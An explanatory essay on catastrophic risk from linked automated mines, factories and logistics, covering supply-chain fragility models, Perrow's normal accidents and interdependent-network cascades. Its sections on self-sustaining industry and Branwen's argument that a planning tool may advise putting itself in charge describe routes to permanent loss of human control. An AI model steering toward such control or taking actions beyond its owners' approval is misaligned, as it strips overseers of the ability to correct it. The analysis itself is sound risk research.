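# Catastrophic risk from linked automated factories, mines and logistics that nobody designed to be dangerous

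## What the risk is, and how far industry is automated and linked

Factories, mines, warehouses and freight fleets have used automatic machinery for decades. More recently, their owners have begun connecting it, so that an order in one company's software can set a robot moving in another company's plant. Owners usually have ordinary commercial reasons for each connection, such as reducing injuries or running a machine through the night. Some researchers in accident theory and AI safety ask whether the connected system could cause very large-scale harm even if every part does roughly what its owner bought it to do.

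An *automated industrial system* consists of machines and software that extract, make, store or move goods, normally with little or no human action. The claim is that many such systems could come to depend so heavily on each other, and so little on people, that a local disturbance or a slow drift of the whole network causes a global catastrophe. *Global catastrophe* means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which historians usually rank as the worst industrial accident, killed thousands. Anyone who defends the claim therefore has to explain how linked industry could do tens of thousands of times more damage than the worst accident at a single plant.

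The claim leaves out the more familiar dangers of weapons, AI built to deceive, and owners who want harm. Every AI system involved may be *aligned*, meaning that it does what its user or owner wants. The trouble may start with a lightning strike, a bad software update or a hostile hacker, provided that the links then cause most of the damage. For example, the claim covers an attacker who locks up a single supplier's scheduling software and so halts a thousand plants that the attacker has never heard of, but not one who wrecks a thousand plants one by one.

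### The layers of an automated plant

An industrial chain might begin at an iron ore mine and end at a factory for machine parts. Driverless trucks carry ore to a crusher, a mill grinds it, a steelworks turns it into steel, and the factory cuts the steel into gears. Engineers usually picture the control of such plants in layers, with devices that do fast, narrow tasks at the bottom and slow, broad decisions at the top.

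Sensors form the lowest layer. They measure things like the level of ore in the bin above the mill, the temperature of a bearing and the position of a truck. The next layer is the controller, a small rugged computer that reads the sensors many times a second, compares each reading with a set value and adjusts a motor or a valve. If the bin gets too full, the controller slows the conveyor. Its program covers that bin and perhaps a few neighbours, and contains nothing about steel or gears.

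A supervisory system collects readings from many controllers, shows them on control room screens, raises alarms, and lets an operator change the set values. The next level is production scheduling, which works over hours and days. It sends each truck at the mine to a particular shovel, and decides which job runs on which machine at the gear factory and in what order. Above that, company planning software handles orders, stocks, purchases and invoices over weeks and months. The companies in the chain are linked largely at this level, since the steelworks' purchase of ore is also the mine's sale.

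In many companies, someone in the office used to print the schedule, read it, and type the settings into the machines. Engineers call the office side information technology and the machine side operational technology. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade body, lists the merging of the two among its main trends for 2026. According to ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, the attraction is real-time data exchange, which makes robots more versatile. The merging also means that nobody has to read the schedule before a machine acts on it.

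The newest addition is AI agents, which are programs built on large AI models. They work towards a goal over many steps and can draw on data from any layer. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Project Eluna as an agentic model that helps warehouse operators make decisions, so a person still makes them. Amazon's DeepFleet is an AI model but not an agent of this kind. Its task is narrower, but it coordinates the movements of the company's robots directly. The head of Amazon's robotics division likens it to a traffic management system for a congested city (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

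### Links, slack and tight coupling

A *link* is any connection through which one system's state or decisions change another's. It can carry data, orders, power or parts. Shared software can also be a link, because the same faulty update can stop two plants that never exchange a message.

Whether a disturbance crosses a link depends on *slack*, the spare stock, time, capacity or alternative suppliers that can absorb it. If the steelworks uses 1,000 tonnes of ground ore an hour and keeps 60,000 tonnes in stock, it can run for 60 hours after the mill's main bearing fails. The repair takes 48 hours, so the furnaces never run short. But if the owner cuts the stock to 20,000 tonnes, because good forecasting software has made the rest look like an unnecessary expense, the same failure leaves the steelworks without ore for 28 hours, even though no component has become less reliable. Stock divided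 by rate of use gives the time before a disturbance crosses the link. Engineers call it *tight coupling* when the disturbance crosses before anyone can act. If the stoppage at the steelworks then halts the gear factory, and the lack of gears halts another business, the bearing has set off a *cascade*, a failure that causes further failures, each of which can cause more.

Links can also form a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output returns as its input and either damps or amplifies a change. The controller on the ore bin runs a damping loop, since it slows the conveyor when the level rises, and the level then falls back. The gear factory's planning software would create an amplifying loop if it ordered extra steel whenever deliveries were late, because the extra orders would lengthen the queue at the steelworks and delay the next delivery further.

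*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that nobody designed into any of its parts. A traffic jam is a familiar example. Every truck at the mine may follow a sensible rule for choosing its road, and the fleet may still jam at the crusher when one road closes. An engineer who tests one truck at a time won't find the fault, because it lies in how the trucks interact.

### Three routes to harm

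The easiest route to picture is a *breakdown of vital supply*, in which a cascade stops the production or delivery of things people need to stay alive, such as food, clean water, medicine, fuel and electricity. For the toll to approach the threshold, the stoppage would have to spread across much of the world and last for weeks or months, and people would have to lack a *manual fallback*, meaning the staff, skills and equipment to run the process by hand.

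In a *runaway interaction*, the machines keep working, but they respond to each other's outputs faster than anyone can follow, and an amplifying loop drives orders, prices or a physical process far outside the range the designers had in mind. It is hard to see how this alone could kill enough people to meet the definition. It is more likely to trigger a breakdown of supply by emptying warehouses or shutting down plants.

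Unlike the other two routes, *self-sustaining industry* doesn't require anything to fail. A group of industries reaches high *closure*, the degree to which it makes everything it needs, including its own machines and robots. It keeps taking land, energy and minerals while people gradually lose the means to redirect it. This route leads to the permanent loss of control, the other half of the definition, and has the least evidence behind it. The closest thing to an early example is a factory near Mount Fuji. Toby Walsh writes in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) that robots made by the Japanese firm FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots there around the clock since 2001. But assembly is only one of many stages of production, and the plant still depends on outside supplies of steel, chips and electricity.

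The idea of a self-sustaining industrial network appeared first in fiction. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories keeps supplying the survivors of a war, uses up the raw materials they need to rebuild, and leaves them no working way to turn it off. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other and need no input from outside. Critch's web is much closer than Dick's network to the claim researchers now discuss, because it grows out of ordinary competition between firms rather than a deliberate wartime project.

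### Automation in 2026

An industrial robot, by the standard definition, is a reprogrammable arm that moves in at least three axes. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that the world's factories had 5 million of them in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, but installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan and by 8 per cent in Germany. The federation expects 655,000 new units in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It separately counts professional service robots, which include most of the machines that carry goods. IFR (2026) reported shipments of almost 250,000 of these in 2025, with transport and logistics the largest use at 117,000.

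China also publishes a tally of "smart factories" in four grades. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a September report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives totals of more than 56,000 plants at the basic grade, more than 9,000 at the advanced grade, more than 500 at the grade of excellence, and 15 at the leading grade. It also puts AI use among large manufacturers at above 30 per cent. That figure needs some care because it may count a firm with one camera that spots scratches as well as a firm whose software runs the whole line, and because the report is partly a showcase for national policy.

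Its two site visits are more informative. At a Shenyang Machine Tool plant at ten in the evening, the reporters found hardly anyone on the floor. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms gripped and clamped them. This is a "dark" factory, which can run without lights because production continues with nobody on the floor. A workshop manager told the reporters that one worker used to mind only one or two machine tools, loading and unloading by hand, and that productivity had since risen by half. The company has converted three of its workshops. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steel group Ansteel, two big mills grind while robots inspect and sweep, and staff control the entire process from a centre two kilometres away.

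Mining trucks show the fastest change. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, gives a world total of 3,832 autonomous haul trucks in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year before, and repeats a forecast of close to 5,000 by 2030. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) had already counted 5,684 by July 2026, including 3,843 in China, but its count includes autonomy-ready trucks that may not yet drive themselves. Mines can also convert trucks they already have. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that a converted fleet of 78 trucks at Roy Hill in Australia has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material.

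These fleets are still a small share of the equipment in the world's mines. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports an estimate that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely driven machines made up 4.2 per cent of key equipment (trucks, surface drills and underground loaders), up from less than 1 per cent in 2020. Ten mines held 30 per cent of these machines, and one Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, had 420 driverless trucks. So a typical mine in 2026 still has drivers, while a few very large ones rely on autonomous machines for much of their haulage.

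Companies usually have good reasons for buying automated systems. Singh describes a simulation, based on American accident records, in which the probability of a truck collision during a morning shift was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet. The result depends on assumptions about how rarely the driverless trucks fail, and field data have not yet confirmed it. Still, a mine manager who automates because of it is trying to keep people alive, and linked automated systems typically come about through decisions like this.

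Amazon is the largest operator of warehouse robots, with more than a million, most of which carry things. In 2012 it bought the robot maker Kiva, whose robots bring whole shelves to a worker who stays in one place. Amazon has only thousands of arms that can grasp a single item or parcel, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that draws on an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics division. Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026. It has also dropped some projects. It announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt's article.

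These totals cover machines but not the links between them. A thousand robots under one scheduler pose a different problem from a thousand robots in separate workshops. The number of links and the slack left at each matter more to the claim about catastrophe than the number of robots, but there is no comparable yearly census of links or slack.

### What people still do

People still work in or near all of these places. Amazon had about 1.5 million workers in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*). But their work is changing. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift trailers, staff now spend more of their time on monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting (Stenlund, 2026, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). Amazon has said that its highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana,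 needs 30 per cent more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering (Automated Warehouse, *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*).

Product variety limits how far factories can run unattended. Unattended production works best where a cell makes one part for weeks on end, and a change in the product mix or one fixture that drifts out of tolerance soon disrupts it, according to *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026). Maintenance sets another limit. Many companies say they have built digital twins, which are computer models of machines kept up to date by live sensor data. A large share of these are only digital shadows, which receive readings from the machine but can't change anything on it. Someone therefore has to be in the building to watch the dashboard and decide what to do. Because that person costs money, the owner has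 a continuing reason to let the model control the machine directly.

Workers also take over when the machines fail. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items from shelf compartments that people find awkward to reach. Between January and March 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's article. In about 19.4 per cent of requests, the software could not plan a pick and passed the job to a person. If both figures cover the same requests, the arm completed at most about 73 per cent of them. Each handover sends the shelf on an extra journey to a human station, which can add to congestion on the floor. Even within one building, a failed pick by one robot can therefore slow down others that are working properly.

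## How separate tools become one system

Separate tools usually become one system through a series of purchases, each of which looks small to the manager who approves it. This section again uses the example of the iron mine, mill, steelworks and gear factory, with a parts warehouse at the end of the chain. The companies and figures are invented, but they show what each purchase saves and who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

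### Six purchases

The mine starts with truck dispatch. It owns 50 trucks, and on most days some of them queue at one shovel while another shovel stands idle. Software that suggests a shovel for each truck lets the mine move the same amount of ore with 44 trucks, so it sells the other six. The mine gets the savings and, for now, bears most of the risk, because it will miss its own targets if several trucks break down in the same week.

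Next, the company that owns the mill connects it to the dispatch software. Trucks now bring the type of ore the mill is ready for, so the company no longer needs to keep two days' worth of crushed ore in front of the mill. It keeps eight hours' worth instead and saves money on piling up the ore and digging it out again. With this smaller reserve, a fault in the dispatch software that would once have disrupted the mine for an afternoon can stop the mill within a shift.

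The third purchase is the forecasting software that leads the steelworks to cut its ore stock from 60 hours' use to 20. At $100 a tonne, running down those 40,000 tonnes frees $4 million for the steelworks. Its customers share the risk, but they have no say in how much ore it keeps and probably don't know the amount.

One of those customers, the gear factory, links its planning software to the steelworks' production schedule. It can now see when each batch will be ready, so it holds two days of steel instead of ten. It also drops its second steel supplier, whose schedule its software can't read. The factory becomes cheaper to run, and the steelworks gains a loyal buyer. But the factory's workers and customers are now more exposed to a stoppage at the steelworks, which they have never dealt with.

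The warehouse begins sending its stock levels to the gear factory every hour. The factory replaces gears as they sell, so the warehouse keeps four days' stock instead of thirty and its owner rents out the empty floor. The risk falls on anyone who needs a spare gear in a hurry, such as a water company with a broken pump or the company that owns the mill.

The sixth purchase turns the chain into a loop. Sensors on the mill detect wear, and its owner lets the purchasing software order replacement gears without human approval. The mill breaks down less often, and the company employs one fewer buyer. But the company also loses some slack, because a good buyer knows whom to call when the usual supplier is out of stock.

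Before these purchases, stocks of 60 hours of ore, ten days of steel and thirty days of gears meant that the mill could stop for about six weeks before the warehouse ran out of gears. Now the warehouse runs out in just under a week. An ordinary 48-hour repair at the mill still does the warehouse's customers no harm, but a three-week repair, which they would not have noticed before, now leaves them without gears for at least two weeks. If the mill itself is waiting for a gear, the gear factory may be waiting for steel that the steelworks can't make without the mill's ore. One gear takes very little steel, and someone who could see the whole circle could probably find some in an afternoon, but each company sees only its immediate neighbours.

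Real companies also struggle to see far up their supply chains. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota lost production partly because of damage to firms several levels up its supply chain, and it set out to map them. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) report in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* that the map reached the tenth level and 400,000 items but was still unfinished.

### Why advice turns into action

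The dispatch software at the mine began by making suggestions, while the purchasing software at the mill places orders. Holden Karnofsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the difference as a single step: after working out the best action, a *tool* shows it to a person, whereas an *agent* carries it out. He found this reassuring because programmers can usually separate working out an action from carrying it out, and stop after the first.

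In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools that only advise people won't stay that way for long. The first reason is economic. Suppose dispatch software needs one second to reassign the trucks and the human dispatcher needs 19 seconds to read and approve the result. Making the software ten times faster saves less than a second, but removing the dispatcher makes the process 20 times faster. As the software gets faster, the dispatcher accounts for more of the remaining delay. People may also stop adding much to the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

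Branwen's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. Dispatch software that can send a few trucks down another road can soon measure how long that road takes, while software that only advises has to wait for a dispatcher to try it. In principle, a system with the power to act can't do worse than an adviser, because it can always do nothing. Branwen grants that this assumes enough data for the system to learn when to hold back. In a mine, gathering that data might mean losing a few trucks. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if a company asks a very good planning tool for the best plan, and the tool is one of the company's best resources, the plan may well be to put the tool in charge.

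The economic argument is convincing where decisions are very fast or very numerous. Branwen's clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. A steelworks that orders ore once a week gains almost nothing by saving a minute of a manager's time. A warehouse that restocks 20,000 kinds of part has reason to automate even if no order is urgent, because nobody can think about each one. Amazon's choice to let DeepFleet direct its robots but keep Project Eluna as an adviser fits this pattern. Branwen also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can delay the change, though the commercial pressure remains.

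Whether software has formal power to act may matter less than it seems. Route-finding apps only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic. If a dispatcher accepts 99 out of 100 suggestions from a piece of software, the software is running the trucks for most purposes.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task. Some of these services do research and development that produces more services. In slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler locates general intelligence in this automated development. A society could therefore automate nearly everything without building a machine that pursues broad goals of its own. Agents would be one product among many, for customers who want them. Drexler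 doesn't dismiss worries about agents, and calls their importance "assumed, not debated" in a passage that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes.

The two views are easier to combine for linked industry than the debate suggests. The invented chain is much like Drexler's picture, with six narrow services that have no goals beyond their own parts of the chain. Branwen explains why the owners let each service act within those limits. The limits improve safety, because an engineer can test a dispatch service against a clear task, restrict it, and replace it if it fails. But they apply to each service separately, and no service had the task of preserving the six weeks of stock between the mill and the customer, which had protected everyone.

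### Drift toward the edge of safety

Managers often keep cutting despite the danger, and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people have some freedom and keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job.

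As people experiment, managers keep trying to lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff keep looking for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push the work toward the third boundary, which is safety. People can constantly tell from the accounts and their own tiredness how close they are to the first two boundaries, but on a normal day they get no signal of the third and may find out where it was only by crossing it.

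Backup protection can make this worse. If a plant has several safeguards, removing one has no visible effect, so it looks like a saving with no added risk. How close one department is to the boundary then depends on what other departments have already removed. The mine's managers thought it safe to sell six trucks because there was a two-day heap in front of the mill, and the mill's owner thought it safe to shrink the heap because the mine had always had trucks to spare. Both were right about the arrangement in place when they last checked, but neither had accounted for the other's change.

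Rasmussen found this pattern in real accidents. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the disaster to decisions about ship design, harbour operations, cargo handling and scheduling. The people who made them were each trying to run their own part efficiently and could not see how their choices would combine. His account is persuasive but hard to test, because after an accident almost any history of savings can look like a drift toward danger.

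Automation could speed up the drift. A program that resets stock levels every night may treat each month without a shortage as evidence that stocks are too high, and cut them as much in one year as cautious managers would in ten. Automation could also stop the drift, because software will enforce a minimum of 60 hours of ore for as long as that rule stays in its settings, however busy the staff are. But someone has to know that 60 is the right number. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argues that competition forces companies to adapt constantly, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

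### A model with a cliff

Rasmussen describes the direction of the drift but not where the edge is. The economists Elliott, Golub and Leduc built a mathematical model in which a supply network has a definite edge and firms can drift to it and stay there.

In the model, firms at the start of the chain need no custom-made inputs and always work. Every other firm needs *m* different custom-made inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Each relationship with a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A relationship might fail because a shipment goes astray or the supplier misreads the order. To produce anything, a firm needs at least one working relationship with a working supplier for every input.

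Let *r* be the probability that a supplier is working. A particular supplier then delivers with probability *xr*, and all *n* suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*. The firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*, and it gets all *m* inputs with that probability raised to the power *m*. In a long chain, a firm is in much the same position as its suppliers, so it should be working with the same probability *r*. This gives the central equation:

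*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

The simplest interesting case has two inputs and two suppliers for each. Writing *y* for *xr*, the equation becomes *r* = *y*²(2 − *y*)². Since *r* also equals *y*/*x*, dividing both sides by *y* gives

1/*x* = *y*(2 − *y*)²

For values of *y* between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest at *y* = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. If 1/*x* is larger than that, no positive value of *y* solves the equation, and the only solution is that no firm produces. The threshold is therefore *x* = 27/32, or about 0.844. At the threshold, *r* is 64/81, so about 79 per cent of firms are still working, but just below it almost no firms in a very long chain are.

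The approach to the threshold gives little warning. When 90 per cent of relationships work, so do about 97 per cent of firms. At 85 per cent the share of working firms is still about 86 per cent, and a further fall of less than one percentage point brings the network down. The length of the chain matters a great deal, however, as the formula shows when one applies it level by level:

| Share of relationships that work | Firms working after 5 levels | After 10 levels | In a very long chain |
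|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | almost none |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | almost none |
| 75% | 47% | under 0.1% | almost none |

In a chain of ten levels, as deep as Toyota's map, production falls steeply but not all at once as *x* declines. A drop from 0.85 to 0.84 has little effect, but a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 takes the chain from nearly full production to nearly none. At 0.75, about half the firms in a five-level chain are still working. Shortening chains therefore helps even if no single relationship improves.

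The threshold rises with the number of inputs each firm needs. With two custom inputs and two suppliers for each, it is 0.844, so the network collapses if about one supply relationship in six fails, a failure rate few companies would tolerate. With ten inputs and two suppliers for each, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.974, so the network collapses if slightly more than one relationship in 40 fails. A third supplier for each input lowers the threshold to about 0.87 in the ten-input case and about 0.65 in the two-input case. The gear factory gave up this protection when it dropped its second source of steel.

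### Why firms stop at the edge

In the second half of the model, firms choose *x*, which was fixed until then. They can pay to strengthen their relationships by visiting suppliers, querying odd instructions or looking for extra sources. Elliott and colleagues compare what a central planner would choose for everyone with what firms choose for themselves.

A planner would never leave the network at the threshold, because a tiny increase in *x* near that point brings a huge increase in output at an ordinary cost. The planner therefore raises *x* until the network is a safe distance above the threshold. If production is worth too little to justify that expense, the planner invests almost nothing.

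A single firm pays the full cost of strengthening its relationships, but part of the benefit goes to its customers and to their customers. If its suppliers are very reliable, it can also spend less on upkeep, because one of its two sources will almost certainly deliver. When all firms reason this way, they invest less and *x* falls. Near the threshold, suppliers start failing more often and competitors drop out. A firm that can still produce then earns more, so upkeep becomes profitable again and firms stop cutting it.

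Elliott and colleagues show that this happens over a range of conditions. When production is very profitable compared with the cost of upkeep, firms keep the network safely above the threshold. When it is barely profitable, they invest nothing and production fails. In between, they settle at the threshold itself. The proof covers very long chains in which firms need three or more inputs, and numerical calculations suggest that the result also holds for two. If new firms can enter the market, competition lowers profits and weakens relationships further, and the threshold is again a natural place for the process to stop.

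A network in this state copes well with single failures, which the model already includes. The danger is a small change that weakens every relationship at once, such as tighter credit or port congestion. Evidence that Elliott and colleagues cite suggests that firms need several quarters to rebuild their relationships. Knowing that a shock may come doesn't necessarily help, since each firm would still prefer the others to pay for protection.

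In the model, small improvements may not make the network any safer. If a government slightly subsidises stronger relationships, more firms produce in normal times, but firms cut their own spending by about as much as the subsidy adds, so the network stays at the threshold. Software that makes deliveries slightly more dependable could plausibly have the same effect. The invented steelworks and gear factory responded this way when they took better information as a reason to hold less stock. A large, lasting improvement can move the network away from the threshold.

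### What the cliff depends on

The result is a theorem about an idealised network and depends on several assumptions, including that firms need multiple custom-made inputs. If they could buy everything on a perfect open market, from any working supplier, the cliff would disappear. In the two-input case, 92 per cent of firms could then produce at *x* = 0.80, however long the chain. The cliff also disappears if each firm needs only one custom input, because output then shrinks gradually as relationships weaken. Imperfect substitutes help less, because a gear factory that uses inferior steel keeps running but passes inferior gears on to its customers.

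Real firms depend on particular suppliers. In March 2000 a fire stopped a Philips semiconductor plant, and Ericsson, which could not get the chips elsewhere, had to halt production. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. In 1998 two strikes at General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, which cost the company about $2.83 billion. Elliott and colleagues use both cases to show that custom inputs matter. Neither case shows that an industry was at the threshold, and neither harmed most of the wider economy.

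The assumption that suppliers fail independently is more worrying, because it may make the model too optimistic. The formula counts a second supplier as a full backup, but if both suppliers rely on the same scheduling software and it fails, the second adds no protection. A long chain in which each firm has, in effect, only one source for each input will almost certainly break somewhere.

The formula also leaves out stocks. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which each firm holds some spare inputs and random drops in productivity hit individual firms. For shocks of a given size, the economy fluctuates but survives if stocks are above a critical level. Below that level, a large economy will almost surely collapse eventually. Very large shocks cause collapse even when stocks are high. The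 fragile state can disappear if firms have enough alternative suppliers and switch to them before the crisis has spread. The model assumes that inputs perish, so it fits food better than iron ore. Martin and colleagues also argue, without modelling the cost of storage, that competition pushes firms to reduce their stocks toward the critical level. They point out that French firms with low stocks or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output than others during the Covid-19 pandemic.

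Calvó López and Golub point out in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that a whole economy can adapt in more ways than any one company in it, because it has more possible substitutes. It also contains many separate supply networks, and only some of them will be near the threshold for collapse at any time. In the model of Elliott and colleagues, a small general shock therefore destroys only part of total output. The damage can still spread, because ordinary goods that the collapsed networks used to make, such as computers, become scarce and expensive, and the extra cost can push networks that had been safe to the threshold.

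## How one failure spreads through connected systems

The supply-network model of Elliott and colleagues gives the share of firms that can work once everything has settled, but not how a single failure spreads, how long that takes or who might stop it. Sociologists, physicists and accident investigators have studied this spread, and they disagree about whether extra links make it more dangerous.

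### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped, which happens from time to time. The plant had a backup, but maintenance staff had left valves on the backup line shut. A relief valve then opened, as it should, and stuck open. A control room light made the valve appear closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was small, but nobody in the control room had seen this combination before.

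Perrow called this a *normal accident*. Such accidents may be rare, but they follow from the design of the system rather than from unusual carelessness. The first of his two conditions is *interactive complexity*, the degree to which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. The invented industrial chain became more complex when the mill began ordering gears from a factory that depended on the mill's own ore. The other condition is tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so surprises are common but people have time to deal with them. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of what might go wrong.

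Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place contradictory demands on their managers. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to carry out a rehearsed plan at once. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise Perrow's conclusion that a large organisation can't be both centralised and decentralised, and so remains prone to normal accidents. They expect AI components to worsen the problem, because systems become harder for operators to understand as these components grow more complex and take on broader roles.

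### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power station were all complex and tightly coupled, yet had very few serious accidents. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, such organisations put safety first, train constantly, often in simulators, and keep backups. They also avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and habits while leaving many decisions to the people nearest the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing.

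Both sides rely mostly on case studies, and both chose cases that favour their own view. Perrow studied systems that had failed, while the Berkeley group studied systems with good records. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the history of American nuclear weapons, which appeared to be a great success for reliability. He found a long series of near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause. These findings count against the optimists' view, although they can fairly reply that none of the near misses ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

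Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is nearly untestable because it sets no date, so forty years without an accident wouldn't refute it. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy discuss, object that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life. Researchers can test the weaker claim that, among similar plants, the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents. In 2001, Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries and found more accidental chemical releases at the more complex ones. That supports Perrow's account of ordinary accidents, but a few dozen refineries provide little evidence about disasters that none of them has had.

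Shrivastava and colleagues think the two theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. At first, people follow the procedures and the organisation is reliable. Then each group adapts the rules to its own convenience, which Scott Snook called *practical drift*. This does little harm while the groups work fairly independently, but when an emergency suddenly requires them to act together, their habits no longer fit and a normal accident becomes possible. Rasmussen describes drift similarly. In linked industry, the worry is that companies still have working habits from a time when there were weeks of stock between them.

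### Two networks that need each other

Physicists have tried to add numbers to Perrow's theory, which has none, by treating infrastructure as a *network*, a set of points, or *nodes*, joined by links. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model, in which two networks depend on each other. The nodes in one might be power stations, and those in the other the computers that control the stations and run on their electricity.

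It helps to start with one network. Each node has *k* links on average, placed at random, and an accident destroys some nodes and leaves a share *p*. The network usually still has one large connected cluster, and the model counts a node as working only if it belongs to that cluster. Let *S* be the share of all the original nodes that do. A node has on average *kS* neighbours in the cluster, and in a random network the probability that it has none is e^(−*kS*). To work, a node must survive the accident and have at least one neighbour in the cluster, so

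*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

When *S* is small, the right-hand side is roughly *pkS*, so a positive solution exists only if *pk* is greater than 1. With four links per node, the network falls apart when *p* drops to a quarter, meaning 75 per cent of the nodes have gone. The cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as *p* approaches this value.

The next case adds a second network, B, with the same average number of links but its own random wiring, and pairs every node in A with one in B. If either member of a pair fails, so does the other. The accident again leaves a share *p* of A's nodes working. Some of these are cut off from A's main cluster and fail, and their partners in B fail with them. B then breaks up a little, which causes more failures in A, and so on.

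Let *P*(*x*) be the fraction of the remaining nodes that belong to the main cluster when a random share *x* of a network remains. After the first round, a share *x*₁ = *pP*(*p*) of A's nodes still works. Only the partners of those nodes remain in B, and a share *x*₁*P*(*x*₁) of B's original nodes stays in its main cluster. Because the two networks are wired independently, B's losses are random with respect to A's wiring. They therefore affect A as if the original accident had left it a share *x*₂ = *pP*(*x*₁). The next round gives *x*₃ = *pP*(*x*₂), and the working share after each round is the latest *x* multiplied by *P*(*x*).

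The cascade ends when *x* stops changing, so that *x* = *pP*(*x*). The working share is then *S* = *xP*(*x*) = *p*[*P*(*x*)]². The single-network equation, with *x* in place of *p*, shows that *P*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*kS*). Putting these together gives

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The only change from the single network is the square, which appears because a node and its partner must both be in their main clusters. To find the threshold, write *u* for *kS* and rearrange:

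*kp* = *u*/(1 − e^(−*u*))²

The right-hand side is smallest at *u* ≈ 1.2564, where it is about 2.4554. If *kp* is lower than this, the only solution is *S* = 0. (The preprint's abstract has 2.445, but solving the equation confirms the main text's 2.4554.) With four links per node, the threshold is *p* = 0.614, so the pair collapses once the accident destroys about 39 per cent of nodes. Just before that point, 31 per cent of nodes still work.

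| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |
| 70% | 9% | none |
| 75% | none | none |

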